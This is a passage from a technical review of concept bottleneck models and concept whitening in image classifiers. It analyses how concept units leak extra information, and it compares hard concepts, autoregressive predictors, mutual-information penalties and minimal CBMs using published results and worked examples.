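| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Each network's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. This makes concept whitening practical to adopt, but it is not evidence that the concepts explain the predictions, because the later layers still receive all the information they received before.

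The main evidence that whitening separates concepts comes from cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Chen and colleagues divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with whitening. It was still 0.85 in an ordinary network with an extra loss for recognising the concepts, so learning to classify concepts does not by itself place them at right angles.

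The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the average directions of two concepts' images. A ratio of 0.94 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees, and 0.35 to about 70. Whitening did move the concepts apart, but the ratio depends only on averages. It doesn't measure differences among images of the same concept, and the leaky wing unit encoded the species in those differences.

Chen and colleagues also measured the AUC of each axis for its own concept, which they call purity, and found it was generally higher than with other methods of finding concept directions. This score does not measure whether the axis also carries information about other concepts.

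In their study of skin lesions, the most important axis had no assigned concept. They trained a network to detect malignant lesions, with the concepts "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm across", and measured each axis's importance by shuffling its values among the images and recording how much the loss rose. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference. The size axis mattered more than most of the 512 axes, but less than the top one. The images that activated the top axis most suggested that it responded to the borders of lesions, which doctors use in diagnosis.

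Chen and colleagues present this as a way to discover new concepts. That suits their purpose, because they designed whitening to make a network's internal layers easier to interpret, not to stop leakage.

### Uncorrelated axes that determine each other

Correlation measures only how well a straight line describes the relation between two quantities. Let U follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let

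V = (U² − 1)/√2

The average of U² is 1, so V has an average of 0. The variance of U² is 2, so dividing by √2 gives V a variance of 1. Because the bell curve is symmetric, U and U³ both average zero, and the covariance is

E[UV] = (E[U³] − E[U])/√2 = 0

Two axes with outputs U and V are therefore already white, and whitening would leave them unchanged. But V is a function of U, so anyone who knows U also knows V exactly.

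Suppose U is the output of the "red wing" axis and V is the output of the "hooked beak" axis. A positive V means the beak is hooked. Suppose also that V is positive exactly when U is above 1 or below −1, which happens for about 32% of birds. A label predictor with two thresholds can then determine the beak's shape from the wing axis without error.

No rotation solves this problem. The pairs (U, V) lie on a parabola, and a straight line crosses a parabola at most twice, however it is rotated. Knowing the value on one rotated axis therefore leaves at most two possible values on the other.

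Zero correlation would guarantee independence if the outputs jointly followed a normal distribution, but concept whitening does not ensure this. With zero correlation, a linear predictor that receives only U cannot estimate V better than always guessing V's average. But the layers after a whitened layer are usually non-linear, so they can use relations that correlation does not capture.

### Correlated concepts have to mix

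Concepts that describe real objects often occur together. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found high correlations among the ten bird attributes most informative about the species. Making the axes of such concepts uncorrelated is a mistake in itself, because faithful scores for them would be correlated.

A small example shows what whitening does in this case. Let c₁ be 1 if a bird has red wings and −1 if it does not, and let c₂ do the same for a hooked beak. Each concept is present in half the birds, and their correlation is 0.6, so they agree in 80% of birds. Suppose a layer has two channels that output exactly c₁ and c₂, so it has no leakage.

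The covariance matrix Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. One valid whitening matrix is its inverse square root, Σ^(−1/2), which has 1.186 on the diagonal and −0.395 elsewhere. The first whitened axis is then

z₁ = 1.186c₁ − 0.395c₂

| Wings | Beak | Share of birds | z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Hooked | 40% | 0.79 |
| Red | Straight | 10% | 1.58 |
| Not red | Hooked | 10% | −1.58 |
| Not red | Straight | 40% | −0.79 |

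The axis z₁ takes four distinct values, one for each kind of bird, so it is enough to identify both concepts. True wing colour carries 0.28 bits of information about the beak, while z₁ carries the full bit, so whitening has introduced leakage into two channels that had none.

Simple checks would miss this. Every red-winged bird has a higher z₁ than every other bird, so the axis has a perfect AUC of 1 for its own concept. Used directly as a score for hooked beaks, the axis has an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.80 for true wing colour, so it looks purer than the concept it represents. The error appears only when a more flexible predictor treats 0.79 and 1.58 differently.

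The axis also gives its highest scores to unusual birds. Four out of five red-winged birds in this example have hooked beaks, but the most activated images, which Chen and colleagues use to interpret their axes, would show only red-winged birds with straight beaks.

Since other rotations are possible, it matters whether the method would choose this one. Its objective is the average of each axis over the images that show its concept. Here each concept is present half the time and each axis averages zero, so that average equals the covariance between the axis and its concept. The objective is therefore

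cov(z₁, c₁) + cov(z₂, c₂)

Kessy and colleagues prove that, among all whitening matrices, only Σ^(−1/2) maximises this kind of sum. In the two-concept case, the sum for Σ^(−1/2) is 1.897, and turning the axes by an angle θ multiplies it by cos θ, so any turn lowers it. Whitening matrices that also reflect the axes reach at most 0.63.

A different whitening, z₁ = c₁ and z₂ = 1.25c₂ − 0.75c₁, keeps the first axis pure. Its sum is 1.8, so the alignment objective favours the solution in which both axes are mixed. No whitening can keep both axes pure, because axes that each depended only on their own concept would be multiples of c₁ and c₂, and their correlation would be 0.6 or −0.6 instead of the zero that whitening requires.

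Whitening has to mix concepts more when they are more strongly correlated. The next table shows the first axis and its output for the two kinds of red-winged bird at three levels of correlation.

| Correlation | First axis | Red wings, hooked beak | Red wings, straight beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.036c₁ − 0.159c₂ | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.186c₁ − 0.395c₂ | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.944c₁ − 1.218c₂ | 0.73 | 3.16 |

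A moderate amount of noise could hide the difference between the last two columns at a correlation of 0.3, whereas at 0.9 one score is more than four times the other.

This example is an illustration rather than a measurement of a trained network. It assumes noiseless channels and concept examples drawn from the same birds used to compute the covariance matrix, whereas Chen and colleagues took their examples from another dataset. A layer with hundreds of channels could also make two axes uncorrelated in other ways, such as by adding the brightness of the background to the wing axis and subtracting it from the beak axis. That would cancel the correlation without mixing the two concepts, but both axes would then leak information about the background.

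Feature maps can also weaken the effect, because whitening uses correlations across positions rather than across images. In a grid of 49 positions, for example, the wing channel might respond at one position and the beak channel at another in half of all images, with neither responding in the rest. The two channels never respond at the same position, so their correlation across positions is about −0.01 and whitening hardly changes them. But the scores that people read are averaged over each image, and those would still have a correlation of 1 after whitening. In later layers, each position covers a larger part of the picture, so wings and beaks are more likely to activate the same positions.

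Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that naturally go together, such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest grouping related concepts and requiring zero correlation only between groups, which would make the covariance matrix block-diagonal. In the bird example, wing and beak could then share a group and stay correlated, but whitening would no longer limit leakage between them.

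### Reading digits from a single axis

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening on handwritten digits from 1 to 6. The task was to decide whether a digit is less than 4, and the concepts were "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3". Their network had five convolutional layers, the last with eight channels. They replaced its final batch normalisation layer with concept whitening, aligned one axis with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left the other six axes unaligned.

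The whitening first passed three checks from the original work. Correlations between the axes fell, the AUCs of the aligned axes rose above 0.9, and images of different concepts became less similar.

They then trained a small convolutional network as a probe to predict one of the three concepts from the full feature map of a single axis. It exceeded 95% accuracy for every concept from every axis, including the axes without a concept. Each digit makes up about a sixth of the images, so always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time. The probe made at least 70% fewer errors than this strategy would.

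A feature map records where a filter responds, so it can retain much of a digit's outline. An aligned axis may respond most strongly to ones while its map still contains a recognisable two. Reducing the map to a single score per image discards this layout, so an axis can have a high AUC for its own concept even when its map contains the others.

The network's final weights were also misleading. Ones and twos matter equally for deciding whether a digit is less than 4, but the "is 1" axis had a weight of 0.874 and the "is 2" axis had a weight of 0.056. Someone reading these weights would conclude that the first concept was about 16 times as important.

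Mahinpei and colleagues report one selected run of this experiment, because most runs gave a high AUC for only one of the two concepts. Choosing a successful run is a reasonable way to show that whitening can pass its own checks and still leak, but it does not show how often this happens. The frequent failures are also a problem for the method. Mahinpei and colleagues report the probe's accuracy only for the whitened network, so the result does not show whether whitening reduced the information in each map.

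More importantly, the probe received the whole map, while the network's final layer received one pooled number per axis, much like the max-pool-mean score. The probe therefore shows that the information was present, but not that the prediction depended on it. The weights could be unequal for other reasons. For example, the six unaligned axes may help identify twos, or the pooled scores may vary more for one axis than for another. When whitening is applied earlier in a network, as in many of the original experiments, the convolutional layers that follow receive the full maps and can use the information the probe found.

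### Comparison with other methods

In a broader test, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared whitening with jointly trained CBMs, with methods that discover concepts from task labels, and with autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images. They used versions of the TabularToy, dSprites and 3dshapes datasets with uncorrelated and strongly correlated concepts, and trained every model with five random seeds.

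CBMs with soft concepts were the purest by the oracle impurity score. Whitening was at least as impure as the unsupervised methods, even though it had received examples of every concept. The ranking was similar for correlated concepts and for uncorrelated ones, which do not require mixing. Forced mixing therefore cannot fully explain whitening's impurity.

The oracle score penalises leakage, but it also penalises an axis for predicting its own concept badly. Whitening never trains the filters to recognise the concepts, so poor alignment may account for part of the result. The comparison is still unfavourable to whitening, since an axis that represents its concept badly is of little use to a reader.

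Full feature maps were also more impure than max-pool-mean scores from the same kind of model, which agrees with the digit experiment. A designer could therefore pass only the pooled scores to the rest of the network. This would limit the information in each axis, but it would also discard spatial detail that the task may need, and it would not remove the dependence between the scores.

### Newer forms of whitening

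Several later designs change the relations between the axes. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, add a constraint that preserves parent-child relations among 21 concepts. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024), in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, use masks to restrict the alignment to the relevant part of an image. They leave correlated concepts to future work, where they propose "softening the orthogonality constraints".

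Barton, Le and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Rudin, one of the original designers, present the most recent variant in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*. They point out that ordinary whitening treats a blue wing, a blue nape and a blue tail as unrelated concepts within a single rotation. Their version reserves a group of axes for each broad concept, such as "beak", with some axes given a specific label, such as "hooked beak", and others left free. An image labelled only "beak" pulls the rotation towards whichever axis in that group already responds most strongly.

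This gives the free axes a more limited role than in ordinary whitening. In one test, Barton and colleagues included birds with blue napes among the examples of nape colour but gave them no separate axis. The images that most activated the nape-colour group's free axis shared a nape colour that none of the labels covered, which the researchers identify as blue. The labelled axes were less reliable. Several of the top images for "green nape" showed green leaves behind the bird. The researchers attribute this to annotation errors, but it also means the axis responded to the background.

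On the bird photographs, with 36 specific concepts and whitening at the seventh layer of a ResNet-18, the new version had an average purity of 0.822, compared with 0.670 for ordinary whitening and 0.77 for a CBM. Purity is again the AUC of an axis for its own concept, so the wing axis in the example with a correlation of 0.6 would get a perfect score. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.616 for what appears to be the same whitened model, with all the other concepts as negative examples, and does not clearly explain the difference. The improvement over ordinary whitening is therefore uncertain, and purity does not measure leakage.

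The new design does not remove the known causes of leakage either. It groups the axes but still decorrelates all of them, including those within a group, so correlated concepts still have to mix. The classifier still uses the full feature maps. The concept examples change only the rotation, as in the original method, and Barton and colleagues suggest training the filters on the concepts as a next step.

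*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) takes a related approach, leaving the network unchanged and making the directions of correlated concepts orthogonal after training. Orthogonality alone guarantees even less than whitening does. The covariance between the scores along two directions u and v is uᵀΣv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations. Unless the layer is already white, this can be far from zero even when u and v are orthogonal.

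*Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (Joseph, Kiem and colleagues, 2025) applied whitening beyond photographs, to networks that represent a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds. The task was to identify which of three stacking patterns a crystal has, and the concepts were three angles between its atoms. Accuracy was 84.94% with whitening and 85.58% with batch normalisation. If the three angles belong to a single triangle, they always add up to 180 degrees, so three axes that followed them perfectly could not all be uncorrelated.

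Joseph and colleagues judged alignment by R², which measures how closely an axis follows a concept but not what else the axis encodes. In one robustness test, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the concept values used in training. At the highest noise level, the whitened network's alignment with the concepts had dropped substantially, but the network still classified about 72% of the crystals correctly, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing among three patterns. Most of its accuracy therefore did not depend on having axes that matched the named concepts.

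## Stricter constraints: hard concepts and penalties on information

With sequential training, extra unsupervised dimensions or whitening, the label predictor still receives continuous values, which can encode leaked information. Researchers have tried two stricter constraints on these values. Hard concepts restrict them to zero or one, while information penalties keep them continuous but raise the training loss when they contain more information than they should. Both constraints can prevent much of the leakage, but a model with missing concepts then loses the accuracy it gained from leakage.

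### What a threshold removes

Rounding turns the leaky wing unit's 0.99 and 0.97 into 1, and its 0.03 and 0.01 into 0, so the unit now encodes the wing colour and nothing about the beak. A hard unit can carry at most one bit. Rounding would also stop the leakage from the perfectly calibrated concept predictor, because its outputs of 0.1 and 0.2 would both become 0.

Hard concepts reduce accuracy only slightly compared with a soft model trained with a heavily weighted concept loss. Parisini and colleagues compared the two on 12 versions of their synthetic datasets. On nine of them, the accuracies differed by at most about two percentage points. On the other three, the label predictor was too simple for the task, and the soft models were 5 to 15 points more accurate. A more flexible label predictor should close that gap without leakage.

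### Two senses of leakage

Parisini and colleagues argue that an independently trained hard CBM cannot leak "by definition". Its concept predictor learns without the task, and rounding removes any remaining extra detail. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage "may always be an issue", even with hard concepts, because many meaningless hard concepts predicted the parity of handwritten digits well above chance.

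These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their baselines differ. Parisini and colleagues compare a predicted concept with its true value. In the random-concept experiment, the hard inputs were the true values, so by this standard there is exactly zero excess information. Mahinpei and colleagues compare the concepts with what a person would expect them to reveal, and nobody expects a random weighting of pixels to reveal whether a digit is odd. The concept labels themselves contain that information, so changing the network cannot remove it.

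The broader sense matters to anyone who takes a hard CBM's accuracy as proof that its concepts explain the task. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, so a long list of concepts can tell classes apart whatever the concepts mean. A biologist could check for this by training the same label predictor on an equally long list of random concepts.

Even in the narrower sense, "by definition" is slightly too strong, because a hard concept predictor's mistakes can carry information. Suppose two species are equally common and half the birds in each have red wings, so wing colour carries no information about the species. The concept predictor misses a fifth of the red wings in one species, which lives in the shade, but makes no other mistakes. It then predicts red wings for 40% of the shade birds and 50% of the others, so its predictions carry about 0.007 bits of information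 about the species. A label predictor trained on the rounded predictions could learn to use this pattern, but an independently trained one cannot, because the true concepts do not contain it.

A hard CBM also removes leaked information only from the label predictor's input. Almudévar and colleagues found that, before rounding, the continuous units of hard models contain about as much information about unlabelled features as those of ordinary CBMs. Software that displays these unrounded probabilities to a doctor would be showing leaky values, even though the diagnosis depends only on the rounded ones.

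### Predicting concepts one after another

Havasi and colleagues aim to keep hard concepts while recovering the accuracy that soft models gain from leakage. They attribute hard models' lower accuracy to missing concepts and to concept predictors that estimate each concept separately.

Estimating each concept separately causes problems when concepts exclude one another. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, each equally likely. A hard CBM samples a zero or one for each concept separately, so it will give the animal both features a quarter of the time and neither feature another quarter. The label predictor's training data included no such animals. A soft label predictor avoids this problem because it can learn which labels usually go with two probabilities of 0.5.

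Their solution is an autoregressive concept predictor, which estimates each concept from the image and from the concepts it has already drawn:

p(c | x) = Πᵢ p(cᵢ | x, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

If the model has drawn "fur", it can now give "scales" a probability near zero. Corrections take more work in this design because correcting a late concept should also change the earlier ones. The model draws 200 lists of concepts with the corrected values held fixed, then weights each list by the probability it had given to those values. If a user confirms that the animal has scales, lists containing fur get almost no weight.

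Havasi and colleagues tested this on the 112 bird attributes and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, and the 22 concepts are conditions such as "severe fever", which the researchers defined from the patients' vital signs. Both concept sets are complete. For concept accuracy in the table, a prediction counts as correct only if every concept is right.

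| Model | Hospital concepts | Hospital score | Bird concepts | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

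The autoregressive model had the best concept accuracy on both datasets. Its label accuracy was the highest on the hospital data and within a point of the best on the birds. It also improved the most with corrections, which quickly made the sequential and joint soft models worse. The joint model with λ = 0.01 identified 82% of the birds but almost never got all of a bird's attributes right.

Leakage, which Havasi and colleagues blame for the soft models' poor concept accuracy, cannot be the whole explanation on the bird data. The independent soft model and the plain hard model train their concept predictors on the same objective, yet the soft model scored 48.1% and the hard model 68.0%. The soft models trained for 60 passes through the data and the hard model for 150, which may account for much of the difference. On the hospital data, where every model had 20 passes, the two scored exactly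 the same. The autoregressive model's gain there, from 38.7% to 41.0%, is therefore cleaner evidence than its larger gain on the birds.

Because the birds' attribute labels depend only on the species, a network that recognises the species after a few attributes can also predict the rest. That would explain why the concept and species accuracies, 81.4% and 81.7%, are so close.

Letting concepts depend on one another could create a new way for information to leak. Park (2026) tested this in another model with such dependencies and found no sign of such leakage. Giving that model all the true concepts raised its accuracy, as it did for an ordinary hard CBM.

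The main practical drawback is computing time. Based on the times per pass that Havasi and colleagues report, the autoregressive model took about five times as long to train as a soft model on the bird data, and about seven times as long on the hospital data.

### A side channel of hard units

An autoregressive predictor cannot supply a concept that nobody has labelled. For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of latent concepts z, which are also zeros and ones but have no labels. Training maximises

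log p(c | x) + log E[p(y | c, z)]

where the average E runs over values of z drawn from the model's own probabilities. The label predictor receives the true concepts c during training, so it has no opportunity to learn a code in the predicted ones.

A user can also switch the side channel off. A small extra network estimates the side channel's value, z, from the concepts alone, and the model averages its answer over those estimates. The predicted label then depends only on the named concepts, with some loss of accuracy.

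Comparing the two modes gives a measure of how complete the concept set is:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

In the task with yellow-legged and black-legged birds, wing and beak supply two of the three bits, so completeness is 2/3. A score of 1 means the image adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide.

The researchers trained models on subsets of the concepts, with 20 latent units for the hospital data and 100 for the bird data. Accuracy matched that of a joint soft CBM when the side channel was on, and that of a hard CBM with no side channel when it was off. Corrections worked as well as in a hard CBM trained on every concept, except on the bird data when the model had only one or two groups of labelled concepts.

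These results are much better than those of the large hybrid CBMs, which barely responded to corrections. But the objective does not prevent z from repeating the concepts or encoding the label. Eight bits are enough to distinguish 200 species, and the bird model had 100 bits. Whether the side channel counts as leakage depends on the definition. Espinosa Zarlenga counts it because it gives task information a direct route to the prediction.

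### Votes instead of probabilities

Rounding discards genuine uncertainty along with the leaked detail. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, used Monte Carlo dropout to try to remove the leakage while keeping the uncertainty.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also leaves it on when the network is in use, so the same image gives slightly different predictions each time. Lockhart and colleagues round each prediction to 0 or 1 and average the results. If 70 of 100 passes predict a red wing, the label predictor receives 0.7. When predictions are confident, all passes agree, so the label predictor receives exactly 0 or 1 and small differences, such as 0.97 versus 0.99, disappear.

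Most of the tests used artificial clusters of points, with a label predictor that copies the majority label of the three nearest training points. In "blobs", the concept is easy to predict but unrelated to the label. In "overlapping blobs", the concept cannot be determined for any point with label 0, so uncertainty about the concept is a clue to the label. The parity task is a version of the digit experiment in which neither concept occurs.

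| Dataset | Soft | Hard | Average of rounded passes | Average of soft passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% | 83.7% |
| Overlapping blobs | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Parity, concepts absent | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 64.9% |

Averaging the rounded passes reduced accuracy to chance on the two tasks where the concepts are useless, and preserved nearly all the accuracy where uncertainty is informative. Averaging the soft passes still leaked information, so the passes have to be rounded before they are averaged.

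However, the average of many rounded answers is still a number between 0 and 1. If the vote shares matched calibrated probabilities, the label predictor could extract the same encoded information from them as from the probabilities. The method worked on the blobs because the network was confident about nearly every point, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent leakage for concepts that are often hard to see. Havasi and colleagues' hard CBM is safer in this respect because its label predictor receives only 0s and 1s.

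The success on overlapping blobs counts as leakage under the standard definitions. The true concept there barely helps predict the label, and the hard model reaches only 51.9% accuracy, while the vote share predicts the label with 95% accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues regard this as legitimate reasoning about uncertainty. A method that keeps such useful uncertainty cannot also reduce the leakage scores to zero. In *Measuring What Matters*, a model that explicitly represents its uncertainty about each concept had the highest leakage of four architectures, with a CTL of 0.108 compared with 0.052 for an ordinary CBM.

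### Confining leakage to part of a tree

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, accept some leakage but restrict where it can act. Their label predictor is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. They build it in three steps:

1. Train a concept predictor and, separately, a tree that uses only the true zero-or-one concepts. Each end point, or leaf, must contain a minimum number of training examples.
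2. For each leaf, take the concepts that led to it and replace their zeros and ones with calibrated probabilities. Then try to grow a further tree from that leaf, with the same minimum number of examples.
3. Attach the new branches to the original tree.

If a leaf can be split only when probabilities replace the hard concept values, the split must use detail that the hard values lack. The split's information gain, or how much it reduces uncertainty about the label, is an estimate of the leakage.

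In their bird model, the hard concepts could not separate the red-bellied woodpecker from the red-headed woodpecker. The added branch separates them by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern exceeds 70%. A birdwatcher who distrusts this rule can ignore it and stop at the original leaf, and the rest of the tree contains no leakage.

The table gives label accuracy for models with decision trees. The digit concepts are measurements such as length and thickness. The bird task uses 45 of its 112 concepts, and the intensive care task is to predict whether a patient will recover.

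| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tree | 47.2% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| Hard tree with leaky branches | 49.6% | 47.4% | 82.1% |
| Soft sequential tree | 48.4% | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Network without concepts | 100.0% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

The leaky branches raised accuracy by at most 2.4 points, so this method is more useful for inspecting leakage than for recovering accuracy. The gain can be larger when the branches use the concept probabilities of a jointly trained model. With λ = 0.1, such a tree reached 83.2% on the digits, but those probabilities no longer measure confidence in the concept, so the added rules are harder to understand.

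On a smaller version of the digit task, only three of the tree's 15 leaves gained leaky branches. The largest leak was 0.23 bits, which raised accuracy at that leaf from 45% to 58%. With probabilities from a joint model, the same leaf leaked 0.97 bits and reached 81% accuracy.

The information gain only approximates leakage. A leaf fixes only the concepts on its own path, and the minimum leaf size can stop a hard tree from growing before it has used all the information in the concepts. Some of the gain may therefore come from how the tree was grown. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also acknowledge that merged trees become hard to read for large datasets.

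Wang and Paschke spread the concepts over a tree. They argue that separating all the classes with random, meaningless concepts takes about m times as many concepts in a tree with m decision points as in a single layer.

### From correlation to mutual information

Unlike hard concepts, penalties leave the units continuous. The failures of whitening show why a penalty on correlation is too weak. A penalty on mutual information also covers the relations that correlation misses.

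Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared both kinds of constraint on models with a continuous side channel. They wanted to stop the side channel from repeating the concepts, which would let the label predictor ignore them. As in Havasi and colleagues' design, the label predictor learned from true concepts, and the task loss could shape only the side channel. They tried three ways of separating the two:

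- Iterative normalisation whitens the concepts and the side channel together, in a few approximate steps.
- A decorrelation loss adds up the squared covariances between concept units and side-channel units.
- A mutual information penalty trains a second network to predict the side channel r from the concepts c. With q(r | c) as that network's estimated probability, the penalty is the average of log q(r | c) over real pairs minus its average over pairs in which c and r come from different images.

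If the concepts help to predict the side channel, real pairs score higher than mismatched ones, and training pushes the difference down.

As printed, the decorrelation loss oddly omits the covariance between each concept and the side-channel unit with the same number. The side channel could therefore copy each concept into its matching unit without penalty. If the code follows the formula, this omission may have made the method look weaker than it is.

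The researchers tested what the label predictor relied on by replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones, then with those of another image chosen at random, and finally by randomising the side channel. For CIFAR-100, the only concept is which of 20 broad groups an image belongs to. Each group contains five classes, so predicting the group perfectly gives only 20% accuracy without other information. The bird concepts are complete, meaning they are sufficient to predict the label.

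| Dataset | Method | Own concepts | True concepts | Random concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No side channel | 11% | 20% | 1% | n/a |
| CIFAR-100 | Side channel, no constraint | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Decorrelation loss | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Iterative normalisation | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual information | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
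| Birds | No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | n/a |
| Birds | Side channel, no constraint | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds | Decorrelation loss | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Birds | Iterative normalisation | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Birds | Mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

On CIFAR-100, neither correlation method helped. Random concepts lowered accuracy by only one point, so the label predictor relied almost entirely on the side channel. With the mutual information penalty, accuracy fell to 8% with random concepts and rose to 83% with true ones, with no loss of accuracy in ordinary use.

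The bird results show why it isn't enough to test a model by correcting its concepts. Iterative normalisation and the mutual information penalty both reached 96% with true concepts, but with random concepts one still identified 60% of the birds and the other 19%. Havasi and colleagues supplied only correct values, so their intervention results don't show whether their side channel repeats the concepts.

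Even the best penalty did not fully separate the concepts from the side channel. Randomising the side channel lowered accuracy on the birds from 76% to 44%, although the bird concepts determine the species and the side channel should have added nothing. Randomising the concepts did not bring accuracy close to chance, as it should have if the model relied on them. The penalty also reduced ordinary accuracy by three points on the birds and five on the knee x-rays.

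The mutual information penalty lowered accuracy when the concepts were unreliable. On a version of the bird data with the original, inconsistent attribute labels for each photograph, the unconstrained model reached 76% accuracy by largely ignoring the concepts. The penalty made the model depend on them more, and accuracy fell to 73%.

### Minimal concept bottlenecks

Separating a side channel from the concepts does not remove leaked information from the concept units. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises the information that the concept layer holds about the image, I(X; Ĉ). This discourages leakage, but it also penalises information about the concept itself, so the penalty conflicts with the concept loss. The paper reports better concept and label accuracy from a version that estimates I(X; Ĉ) explicitly.

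Almudévar and colleagues (ICLR 2026) penalize only the information a unit carries beyond its concept. Their minimal CBM aims to bring I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) to zero for every concept j, where Zⱼ is the unit's value, X is the image and Cⱼ is the true concept. Once the true concept is known, the unit's value should provide no further information about the image.

This quantity is hard to compute directly, so they construct the units in a way that gives it a simple upper limit. The network computes a value mⱼ(x) from the image and adds random noise from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each concept also has a fixed target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If the unit's value always followed a normal distribution around the target, it would contain only the concept. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another,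 gives the gap between this ideal and the actual unit. For two normal distributions with a variance of 1, it is

½(mⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

Its average over the data is never smaller than I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), so reducing the squared distance also limits the leakage. The full training loss is

L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C + γ Σⱼ (mⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²

where β and γ set the weights of the concept loss and the penalty.

The penalty limits leakage only if the unit is noisy. Suppose mⱼ is 3.2 for species A and 2.8 for species B, both red-winged. Without noise, the difference identifies the species, and it would still do so if the values moved to 3.002 and 2.998, where the penalty is negligible. With noise of variance 1, the values for the two species overlap almost completely. The formula then limits the information about species to 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), compared with one bit without noise.

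Almudévar and colleagues removed some concepts from each dataset and measured how much information the units still contained about the removed features. The first table gives the share of the uncertainty about those features that the units eliminated, beyond what the true concepts did. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain artificial images of objects, and the label in both is the object's shape.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
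|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Autoregressive hard CBM | 28.2% | 18.4% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7% | 2.5% | 18.0% | 3.4% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 6.7% | 0.2% | 18.1% | 2.8% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% |

The second gives task accuracy.

| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
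| Autoregressive hard CBM | 24.2% | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 92.7% | 100.0% | 72.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 46.0% | 32.2% | 70.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal CBM, high γ | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

On the artificial images, a high γ removed all of the leakage but also most of the accuracy, leaving the minimal CBM about as accurate as the hard one. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss should not count against the method, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. It is still a serious drawback for someone who needs a working classifier, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks models with missing concepts can avoid it.

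The Shapes3D result at low γ shows that the measure can miss leaked information about the label. The units revealed only 2.5% about the removed features (floor and wall colour), which looks like a nearly clean bottleneck. But the model was right every time, while the concepts alone support an accuracy of about 30%, so its units must have carried the object's shape, which is the label. A designer choosing γ from the first table would have missed this leakage. Almudévar and colleagues suggest choosing γ with the oracle impurity score, which tracked their measure fairly well on all five of their datasets, but that score also ignores information about the label.

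The penalty was much less effective on real photographs. On CIFAR-10 it barely changed the information in the units, and on the bird images the reduction was not much larger than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues say that removing leakage completely remains difficult for highly varied data and may need a more capable network.

Uncertainty about the concepts is probably another reason. If a concept is present with probability p given the image, the value of mⱼ that minimises the average penalty is 3(2p − 1). This is 1.8 for a probability of 0.8 and 2.4 for 0.9, so minimising the penalty itself leads to different values of mⱼ for the two kinds of image. The noise makes this difference harder to detect but doesn't remove it. Concept accuracy was only about 85% on CIFAR-10, so many of its concepts must have been uncertain.

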